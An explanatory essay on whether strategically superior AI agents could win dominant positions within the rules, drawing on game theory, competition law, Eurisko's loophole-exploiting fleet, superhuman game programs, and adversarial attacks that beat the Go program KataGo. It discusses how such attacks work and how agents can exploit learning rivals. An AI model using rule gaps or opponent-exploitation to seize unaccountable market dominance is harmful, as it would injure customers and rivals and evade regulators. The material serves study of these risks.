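# Outcomes of competition between advanced AI agents that obey the rules

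## What does it mean to gain a dominant position within the rules?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Companies sell agents that write software, shop and send messages for their owners. When two owners want different things, their agents compete. This raises the question of whether an agent that is a better strategist than people or other agents could come to dominate a market, a game or an institution without breaking any rules, and in a way nobody foresaw.

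Much of the striking evidence about competing AI agents concerns agents that lied or fixed prices. Courts and referees can punish rule-breakers or void their wins, but they have no such grounds for acting against a lawful winner, so evidence about cheating does not settle questions about lawful dominance. There is little direct evidence on those questions. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for a handbook on the economics of AI, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow large when many agents respond to one another, and that there are few tests of how AI agents perform in such settings.

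### Two shops and a price

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Suppose two shops, North and South, sell the same lamp, which each buys for $6. Each must charge $10 or $9 without seeing the other's choice. A hundred customers each buy one lamp from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the shops if the prices match. The profits are as follows:

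| | South charges $10 | South charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
| North charges $10 | North $200, South $200 | North $0, South $300 |
| North charges $9 | North $300, South $0 | North $150, South $150 |

The shops are the players, the prices are their strategies and the profits are their payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If both shops charge $10, either can raise its profit from $200 to $300 by cutting its price, so this is not an equilibrium. If both charge $9, a shop that goes back to $10 loses every customer. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to charge $9, although both would earn more at $10.

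Two shops that set prices to maximize their own profits are playing a general-sum game, because their total profit varies with their choices and their interests partly coincide. If each owner instead cares only about serving more customers than the other, the same choice of prices becomes a zero-sum game, like chess. One shop's lead is then exactly the other's deficit, so the better player can gain only what the other loses. In a general-sum game, a better player may make everyone richer, or may take nearly all of the new wealth while leaving its rivals no poorer than before.

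Strategic skill doesn't help the profit-seeking shops. Charging $9 is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a brilliant pricing agent earns no more than a simple program that always charges $9. (Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, which is unrelated to a dominant position.) A better strategist can gain an advantage only when the best move depends on what the rival will do, or when there are too many possible moves for anyone to search them all.

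AI agents may also have options that people lack. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Tennenholtz on players that can read each other's source code. Such a program can cooperate only if its rival's code does the same, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round of a game like this one. For the shops, cooperation means charging $10, whereas an official who had worked out the equilibrium for human shopkeepers would have predicted $9.

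### Skill, money and the purpose of a rule

If South instead pays $9.50 for each lamp and the rest of the example stays the same, it would lose money on every sale at $9. It therefore stays at $10 and sells nothing, while North charges $9 and serves all hundred customers. North has gained the whole market without breaking any rule because it pays less for its lamps, not because it did anything clever.

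Strategic superiority is the ability to choose better actions than one's rivals when the result depends on what everyone does. Money, computing power and cheap supplies are separate advantages, and an experimenter can distinguish them from strategic superiority by making the contestants trade places. For example, if two agents sell lamps and the one with the cheaper supplier has more customers, the experimenter can swap their suppliers. The advantage came from the supplies if the customers move to the agent that now has the cheap lamps, and from the agent itself if they stay.

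Separating skill from resources gets harder with time, because skill can turn into resources. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which a firm's agents generate data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm copies the improvement to every agent it runs. Costs then fall as the firm grows, which favours concentration. They add that some traditional limits on firm size, such as slow communication between people and the need to stop staff from shirking, may not apply to a firm made of AI agents. An agent could therefore win through skill in its first year but rely on accumulated data by its tenth. If it traded places with a rival in year ten, the result would be attributed to the data.

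We also need to separate the letter of a rule from its purpose. Suppose the town forbids any shop to charge less than $9, to protect small shops, and North charges $9 but adds a free bulb. North has followed the letter of the rule but defeated its purpose. Below, "rule-abiding" describes conduct that breaks no stated rule of the setting, whether or not it serves the rule's purpose. This definition makes the question answerable because people can check conduct against a text more easily than against an intention, though institutions often disagree over what their own texts require.

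### "Strategically superhuman" agents

One proposal from the AI safety literature deliberately combines skill and resources. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 forum post by the user benwr, argues that people who fear losing control to AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning agents better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting how people and groups will behave, building coalitions, and planning over years while gathering the means to carry out the plan. Such an agent could be bad at many other tasks, such as turning a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay someone else to do them.

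benwr puts the point of no return at the creation of such an agent with neither goals compatible with human interests nor enforced limits on its capabilities. A commenter objected with the case of a small agent on a laptop that meets neither condition and has little money. Surely humanity has not lost on the day somebody switches it on. benwr answered that this agent does not qualify, because an agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups in action. The commenter was still doubtful. Even very capable groups of people are not all that powerful without resources, and an agent that out-planned people and also had $10 billion could plainly do some damage.

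The reply saves the definition, but if having the means to win is part of what makes an agent superhuman, then "strategically superhuman agents win" is nearly true by definition, and nobody can learn from it whether an agent won through strategy or money. The combined notion is a reasonable warning sign, since harm depends on what an agent can actually do in its situation, but a hypothesis about competition would need to separate strategy from means first. benwr concedes that the milestone is vague and would like to make it more precise.

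Another exchange under the post is about whether AI might never become "better than the best human groups", because people who use AI tools also become better strategists and so keep raising the standard. benwr thinks this is possible but does not rest much hope on it, since AI systems could adopt many of the same aids. Any test therefore has to state whether the human side has AI help, because a company with its own agents is a very different opponent from a person alone.

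Greater ability does not always bring an agent a greater share of the market, because an agent can lose customers who know how capable it is if its business depends on trust. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a client who may prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system because the client can be certain that the human, but not the AI, is unable to hack the client's accounts.

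### What competition law permits

Competition law has dealt with dominant firms for more than a century, and neither American nor European law forbids a firm from gaining a dominant position by being better at business.

In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it an offence to monopolise trade. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), a firm commits the offence if it has monopoly power in the relevant market and acquired or maintained that power wilfully, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell and three companies it controlled had 87 percent of the national business in accredited central-station alarm services. They had won it largely by dividing up territories, buying competitors and using pricing to contain the rest, so the Court did not have to rule on a firm that had won the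 same share by acumen alone. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, nevertheless says without qualification that a monopoly won by superior products, innovation or business acumen is legal. It adds that courts seldom find monopoly power below 50 percent of sales, and that the firm's lead must be one that competitors and new entrants cannot soon reduce.

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abusing a dominant position, but not holding one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) define dominance as economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition by acting, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. A firm may lawfully gain such a position through its "skills and abilities", even if less efficient rivals disappear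 as a result.

The presumption about market share comes from the European Court of Justice's *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, had held a stable share of about 50 percent of the organic peroxides market. The Court treated a share of that size as evidence of dominance in itself, except in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission now adds that dominance is generally unlikely below 40 percent, and that a high share in a fast-growing market may not last.

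AKZO was fined for how it treated ECS, a small producer of flour additives. When ECS began selling to the plastics industry, AKZO threatened to undercut it in flour additives, at a loss if necessary, and then offered low prices to ECS's customers. The Court held that prices below average variable cost, the part of the cost that changes with the quantity produced, are abusive when a dominant firm uses them to eliminate a competitor. Prices above average variable cost but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The distinction between skill and resources matters here too, because the Court reasoned that such prices can drive out firms that may be just as efficient but have less money to outlast a price war.

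The second line would be awkward to apply to a machine. The European Commission holds that abuse is an objective concept that generally does not require proof of intent, but whether pricing in the middle band is abusive still depends on whether there was a plan. An agent that had arrived at those prices by trial and error, with no plan that an investigator could find, would be a hard case under this rule.

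European law also includes some of its purpose in the rule itself. A dominant firm can comply with other legislation and still breach Article 102, and the European Commission treats the misuse of regulatory procedures to keep competitors out as a strong indication of unlawful conduct. A dominant firm may also have to give up practices that its smaller rivals remain free to use. An agent's unchanged behaviour could therefore become unlawful because its market share had grown. Abbott (2026) complains in *Competing Too Well* that the guidelines leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition has become exclusion. If he is right, a designer cannot keep an agent within European law just by giving it a list of forbidden moves.

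### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. For three firms with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the sum is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. The maximum is 10,000, for a single seller. The U.S. Department of Justice's explanation of this measure, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, classes markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

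The Gini coefficient instead measures inequality. It is the average difference in share across all ordered pairs of firms, including each firm paired with itself, divided by twice the average share. In the same market, the gaps between the three firms are 30, 50 and 20 points, which add up to 100. Each gap occurs twice among the nine ordered pairs, so the average difference is 200/9, or about 22.2. Dividing this by twice the average share, 66.7, gives a coefficient of 0.33. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal. Its maximum is 0.67 with three firms and approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

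The two measures can disagree badly, as some invented markets show.

| Market | Sum of squared shares | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal firms | 1,000 | 0 |
| Three equal firms | 3,333 | 0 |
| Shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent | 4,600 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus seven firms that sell nothing | 4,600 | 0.80 |

Counting AI agents that sold nothing raises the Gini coefficient but doesn't change the sum of squared market shares, so readers need to know whether a reported Gini coefficient of 0.8 includes those agents. Neither measure tracks which firm has which share. If three firms take turns holding 60 percent of the market, every month looks equally concentrated, even though none of them stays dominant.

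### A form of the claim that evidence could defeat

An agent gains a dominant position within the rules if, by choosing better actions and breaking no rule, it takes more than half of the sales, wins, wealth or votes and keeps that share for a period fixed in advance while its rivals try to adapt. To test whether one will, all contestants get the same written rules, money, computing power and information, and rotate through any positions that carry an advantage, so a lead that depends on unequal resources doesn't count.

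The threshold of one half comes from competition law and suits a contest with several rivals. Between two players, half is an equal share, so the threshold should be higher. A large share is also weaker evidence of dominance than it seems. An agent may hold 60 percent of a market only because it offers the best price every day, and would lose its customers as soon as it stopped. That agent is not dominant, because its rivals still constrain it, which benefits its customers. A better test is whether the leader keeps its lead if it raises its price or plays carelessly for a while.

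Showing that nobody anticipated an outcome requires a written record of predictions, since almost any result will have surprised somebody. The people who wrote the rules, or forecasters who have studied them, would have to record beforehand who they expect to win and, separately, by what means. It is often possible to predict the winner without predicting the method. A person playing a strong chess program, for example, can be sure of losing without knowing which move will do it. The means matter more to a regulator, because most rules have to describe the conduct they forbid.

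## Have game-playing machines won in ways people did not foresee?

In 1981 a program called Eurisko helped win a war-game tournament with a fleet that looked absurd to most players. The game, Traveller, gave each entrant a trillion credits to spend on up to a hundred spaceships, under about 200 pages of rules. Its designers had modeled the game mathematically, and their computer runs had convinced them that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Few later cases include such a clear prediction by the game's designers.

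### Eurisko's fleet

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, who wrote Eurisko, described its method in *EURISKO* (1983). He gave the program a starting fleet close to the designers' favourite. The program changed the number, size or weapons of the ships, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one, and looked for a general rule that would have picked the winner. It used those rules to guide the next round of changes. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984) reports that it simulated about 10,000 battles in total.

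Eurisko's winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most other entrants brought about 20 lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire sank 15 of Eurisko's ships and five of the enemy's, leaving 81 against 15. After five exchanges, the enemy had no ships left.

Eurisko also exploited gaps in the rules, using tactics that were legal but had little to do with naval strategy. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The fleet also included one tiny ship, so agile that no normal enemy could hit it. Because the rules allowed repairs during a battle, a losing player could leave that ship in front, withdraw and repair all the others, and start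 again. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

Lenat did much of the work himself. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he went through the results, deleting rules he thought bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he caught errors and recognized some important ideas that it had undervalued. Because he was presenting his own invention, he is more likely to have overstated Eurisko's share than understated it.

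Another reason for caution is that the runner-up had also found most of the idea. Its fleet too had heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, though it was less extreme and lacked the unhittable ship. The entrants also had unequal resources, since Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computing time by the time Lenat wrote his paper. The tournament shows that a person with a program could surprise the rule-makers, but not how much of the result was due to the program's skill, Lenat's skill or the computing time.

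The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to close the known loopholes, and banned repairs. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. The changes made many of Eurisko's old designs useless, but some of its general rules still worked, such as a preference for designs that were nearly extreme. The new fleet was fast and had no armour. Experienced players jeered at it, as they had at the first one, but it won despite the rule changes. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, and he did not enter again.

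### From move 37 to Stratego

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game completely surprised both Lee and the commentators (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The low probability alone proves little, since a foolish move can be just as rare, and Move 37 became famous because a winning program chose it.

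A similar case came from poker in 2019, when Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* described Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had learned by playing against copies of itself, without studying human games. Pluribus often made "donk bets", in which a player who merely called at the end of one betting round opens the next round with a bet. Conventional wisdom was that this was a mistake, and the professionals did it far less often. Self-play also confirmed some of the professionals' beliefs, such as that merely calling is a weak opening play.

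Machines took longer to play Stratego well. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places DeepNash third on the Gravon games platform, but the best human players were still better.

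That changed in 2025, when the program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned an extra $100 for each win. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ataraxos works. The program learns by playing itself, and a second neural network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against them and shifts towards the moves that do best. Training cost only a few thousand dollars.

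The same techniques beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side. In 2026 another program beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players act in real time and see only part of the map. It won 189–67 (74 percent) against one and 32–18 (64 percent) against the other, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play (Straka, Lisý and Schmid 2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*). These results show that machines can beat the best people at games with a great deal of hidden information, but not whether anyone could have foreseen how the machines would win.

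Diplomacy is closer to business and politics, because its seven players must make alliances to succeed. In the full game they negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 such games online, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. The rules allow players to break promises, so a lie that would be fraud in a market is allowed in the game. A win at Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence about what an agent could achieve while obeying commercial law.

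Surprising play can also be a handicap in Diplomacy because, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, a strange move may need an ally to understand it before it can work. Bakhtin and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the game without messages in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They argued that self-play alone is insufficient when a program needs people's cooperation, so they trained their program, Diplodocus, to win while staying close to human habits of play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than every other participant who had played more than two games.

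### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the position of someone watching a much better player. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that an author cannot write realistic characters much smarter than the author. In chess, a person who could always predict a champion's next move could play that move, and so would be at least as good as the champion. A weaker player therefore cannot always predict the champion's moves, but can still predict the win from the champion's goal and past results.

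In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes the unpredictability of a champion's moves from randomness. Suppose an observer gives each possible move a well-calibrated probability, so that moves given a 10 percent chance happen a tenth of the time. If a machine replaced the champion and picked moves at random with those same probabilities, the observer would predict single moves just as accurately, but the machine would play much worse. The champion's moves depend on the position in ways the observer cannot see, and the forecast that the champion will win relies on that dependence.

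The argument works only if the observer knows the player's goal and has good evidence that the player is better than this particular opponent. Chess meets both conditions because its rules define winning and there are long records of results. But a record of beating strong players is poor evidence of how a program will do against an opponent that plays very differently.

### Weak players who beat strong programs

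KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against it. The attacker could query a copy of KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond in any position, and KataGo did not change while the attacker learned. The attacker was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman setting.

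The attacker plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

More thinking time helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games when allowed ten million "visits" per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. Visits measure how much a Go program searches through possible continuations. The attack was also simple enough for a person to copy. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional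 would beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that defence and two of their own. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original type. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program.

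| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

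The rows come from different attackers, so they do not show the effect of search alone. All but the first attacker used some form of the ring. The first led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from taking a stone back.

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against a fixed attack took little compute, and after nine rounds the program lost only a few percent of games to attacks it had already faced. But a new attacker could still find a variation that worked, often one that a human beginner would have handled easily.

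Skill at Go is therefore not a single ladder. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. An observer who relied on KataGo's record would have confidently predicted the wrong winner. The Stratego result calls for the same caution, because Niemeijer had only 20 games in which to find a weakness, while the Go attackers trained for hundreds or thousands of days of processor time. (There are strategies in zero-sum games that no opponent can exploit, but ordinary self-play did not find one in Go.)

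A rival may therefore not need a better agent than the market leader's. A copy of the leader's agent to practise on may be enough, and a leader that sells its agent to the public provides one. The Go experiments favoured attackers in one respect because the defended programs stayed fixed while the attackers trained, whereas a company could update its agent as soon as it noticed unusual losses.

### What people learned afterwards

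People can learn to understand some moves they did not foresee. Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game. They searched its neural network for patterns that accompanied its plans, and kept those that were absent from human games and that another program could learn. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's analysis, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

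| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster faced only 12 or 16 positions at a time, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player gained one answer. There was no comparison group, and the second set of positions may have been easier. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson but missed it in a related one afterwards. The idea was to take more space on the board instead of winning back a pawn. Because the team kept only ideas that another program could learn, the results cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human reach.

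There is much more evidence from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of the improvement, because quality rose even among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice.

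Access to the new programs seems to have been important for players' improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which professionals in the Korean army, who could not use the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The same review puts the overall gain at about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving more. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) adds that seeing an AI's reasoning appears to improve human decisions.

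AlphaGo's effect on the game of Go is easy to overstate. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that the burst of change in openings was brief and small compared with earlier upheavals, such as the one in the mid-20th century. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. The rise therefore began well before AlphaGo, around when weaker programs started to improve.

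Learning did not close the gap either. Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates still climb as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals now enter more complicated positions than their predecessors did, but they handle them less reliably than the programs do.

### Beyond games with fixed rules

All these programs practised on an exact simulation of the contest that they could run many times. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, and Sokota and colleagues expect their method to be useful for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Eurisko could simulate its battles because the Traveller rules specified the effect of every shot. Competition statutes don't specify how customers will respond to a new product, so an agent in a market has to learn that from data or expensive trials, and its practice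 is only as good as its model of the customers.

A win is also harder to predict outside games. An observer of chess knows that both players are trying to win, whereas a firm's agent might be pursuing profit this year, market share in ten years, or a goal its owner described badly. People can respond in ways a chess opponent cannot. The Traveller organisers rewrote their rules and then threatened to end the tournament. Customers can leave, and weaker rivals can combine against a leader.

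The forecast that machines would win in surprising ways is better supported. Lenat thought Eurisko did well because people had explored few of the many possible designs in Traveller, and because any hundred-page model of the world is bound to have gaps. Human entrants mostly applied what they knew about real warfare, while the program worked from the written rules. Long rulebooks are also common outside games. Where the text alone determines the result, as in an auction formula or a voting procedure, an agent could search for gaps much as Eurisko did.

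Hindsight may also be less useful in business than it was in Go. Professionals improved within two years because they could run strong programs at home and study as many games as they liked. A firm whose agent had found a profitable strategy would have a strong reason to keep both the agent and its reasoning secret. Its rivals would then be more like the Korean army players, who could not practise with the programs their peers were using.

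## How much can a better strategist gain, according to game theory?

In some contests, there is a limit to how much a firm can win by keeping a superior agent secret. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value, an average result that either player can secure however clever the other is. Game theorists call a strategy that secures this value a minimax strategy.

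In the children's game of odds and evens, two players each show one or two fingers at the same time. The player called Even wins $1 from Odd if the total is even and pays Odd $1 otherwise. If Even chooses by tossing a fair coin, it wins half the rounds on average, whatever Odd does. Odd can protect itself in the same way, so the value of the game is zero. Odd would gain nothing on average even if it knew everything about Even except how the next coin would land. A more skilled player can gain only when the other departs from minimax play, which here means tossing the coin. If Even shows one finger in 60 percent of rounds, for example, Odd can always show two and gain an average of 20 cents a round.

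The guarantee helps only a player that can find the minimax strategy. KataGo had not found one for Go, which is why a much weaker program could beat it. The guarantee also holds only when a player faces a single opponent. In six-player poker, the other five can cause a player losses that no strategy of its own can prevent. Finally, the guarantee protects a player from losses but doesn't help it exploit an opponent's mistakes. A player that always tosses the coin gains nothing on average, even against a foolish opponent.

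### How much memory helps

Tossing a coin is a simple defence, but a program may be unable to randomise once play begins. Ben-Porath (1993) studied such players in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. Each player picks a machine, possibly at random, and the two machines then play the same zero-sum game repeatedly. A machine with few states soon falls into patterns, so one would expect a rival with more states to identify it and beat it from then on.

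The rival needs an exponentially larger machine to gain a lasting advantage. Ben-Porath proved that as both machines grow, the average result approaches the value of a single round, even if one machine's size is the square, the cube or any other fixed power of the other's. In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) showed that a machine needs roughly 2ⁿ states to beat every opponent with n states in all but a finite number of rounds of that game. Against opponents with 50 states, it needs about a quadrillion states.

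Engineers usually count memory in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of states. An agent with twice as many bits as its rival therefore has the square of its rival's number of states, which gives it no advantage in the limit. Ten times as many bits would give it none either. But the theorem is about a small game repeated forever, in which the players have nothing to discover except their opponent's habits. It has little bearing on a single game of Stratego, where most of the difficulty is in finding good moves.

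### Moving first

General-sum games, which include most business, have no such ceiling. The standard example is Cournot's model, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. Suppose that the price is 12 minus total output and that production costs nothing. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns q × (12 − q − r), so its best choice of q is (12 − r)/2. If the firms choose simultaneously, the only equilibrium is for each to make 4 units. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

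If one firm publicly and irrevocably commits to an output q before the other chooses, it knows that the follower will respond by producing (12 − q)/2, which makes the price (12 − q)/2 as well. The leader therefore earns q × (12 − q)/2, which is greatest when q is 6. The follower then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
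|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms choose at once | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One firm commits first | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both firms commit to 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The leader ends up with two-thirds of all sales, more than the one-half threshold for a dominant position, and customers pay less than before. The leader has this advantage because it moves first. It is no better a strategist than the follower, which would have the same advantage if the firms traded places.

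The leader's gain also depends on being unable to change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader could raise its profit to 20.25 by cutting its own output to 4.5. A follower that expected this cut would have produced more than 3. Software may make such commitments easier to believe, since a rival that can read an agent's code can check what the agent will do.

### Exploiting a rival that learns

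A firm does not need to announce its commitment if its rival learns from experience. Many learning programs have a mathematical guarantee that limits their regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole history and what the learner earned. For a no-regret learner, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a common method called exponential weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have had high payoffs so far. With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, a suitably tuned version has an expected regret of at most 2h√(ln k / n) per round. For two actions, payoffs of up to $1 and 10,000 rounds, this limit is less than two cents a round, even if an enemy chooses the payoffs.

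The guarantee compares the learner only with fixed actions on the same history, and a clever opponent can shape that history. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that, under mild assumptions, such an opponent, which they call the optimizer, can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. This value is what the optimizer could earn in a single round by committing first, as the leader does in the Cournot example. The optimizer plays its commitment strategy, adjusted slightly to break ties, until the learner has adapted. In a version of the Cournot game with a finite list of outputs, a firm that made 6 units every day would eventually teach a learning rival to make 3.

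Some learners lose much more than this. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) describes a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item's value to the buyer varies randomly, and is 25 cents in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the rest. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 25 cents a round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

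The seller can do better by changing the price partway through. The buyer may bid either nothing or $1, and a $1 bid always wins the item. The seller charges a winning bidder nothing for the first 600 rounds and the full $1 after that. The buyer's program keeps a running total for each bid, separately for each value of the item, and nearly always makes the bid with the higher total. (Such learners are called "mean-based", and they include exponential weights.) When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents a round in the first half and loses 50 cents a round in the second, so the total for bidding $1 stays positive until the end. When the item is worth 25 cents, that total stays positive only until round 800. The seller therefore earns $1 in every round from 601 to 800 and in about half of the remaining 400, when the item is worth 50 cents, for $400 in all.

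With a longer menu of bids, the seller can take almost all of the $600 that the items are worth to the buyer, even without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

The seller breaks no rule of the auction, and the buyer could bid nothing at any time. Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay $1 for something worth 50 cents is an obvious mistake only to someone who knows the seller's schedule. A buyer that has had 600 free items cannot tell whether the first high prices are temporary or permanent. A buyer that never bids above the item's value loses less. In one auction designed for such a buyer, the seller earns $350.

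### Learners that resist

A small game from Deng and colleagues' paper illustrates what the learner is missing. The optimizer picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first, and 0.02 stands in for a small quantity in the original proof.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best commitment earns the optimizer nothing in this game. Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always chooses the column with the highest total payoff so far. During the first half the learner plays Left, whose total rises to 10, while Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. After the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's total falls below Right's within about ten rounds. Middle is now the best reply to Bottom, but its total does not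 get back to 0 until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 490 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each.

The learner finishes with a total of about zero, and no single column would have done better, so its regret is also about zero. But if it had played Middle in all the rounds in which it played Right, it would have gained about 490. Swap regret measures this second kind of loss, which is how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action with another one wherever it occurred. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can earn no more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. Hartline describes a known method for getting this protection by converting any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

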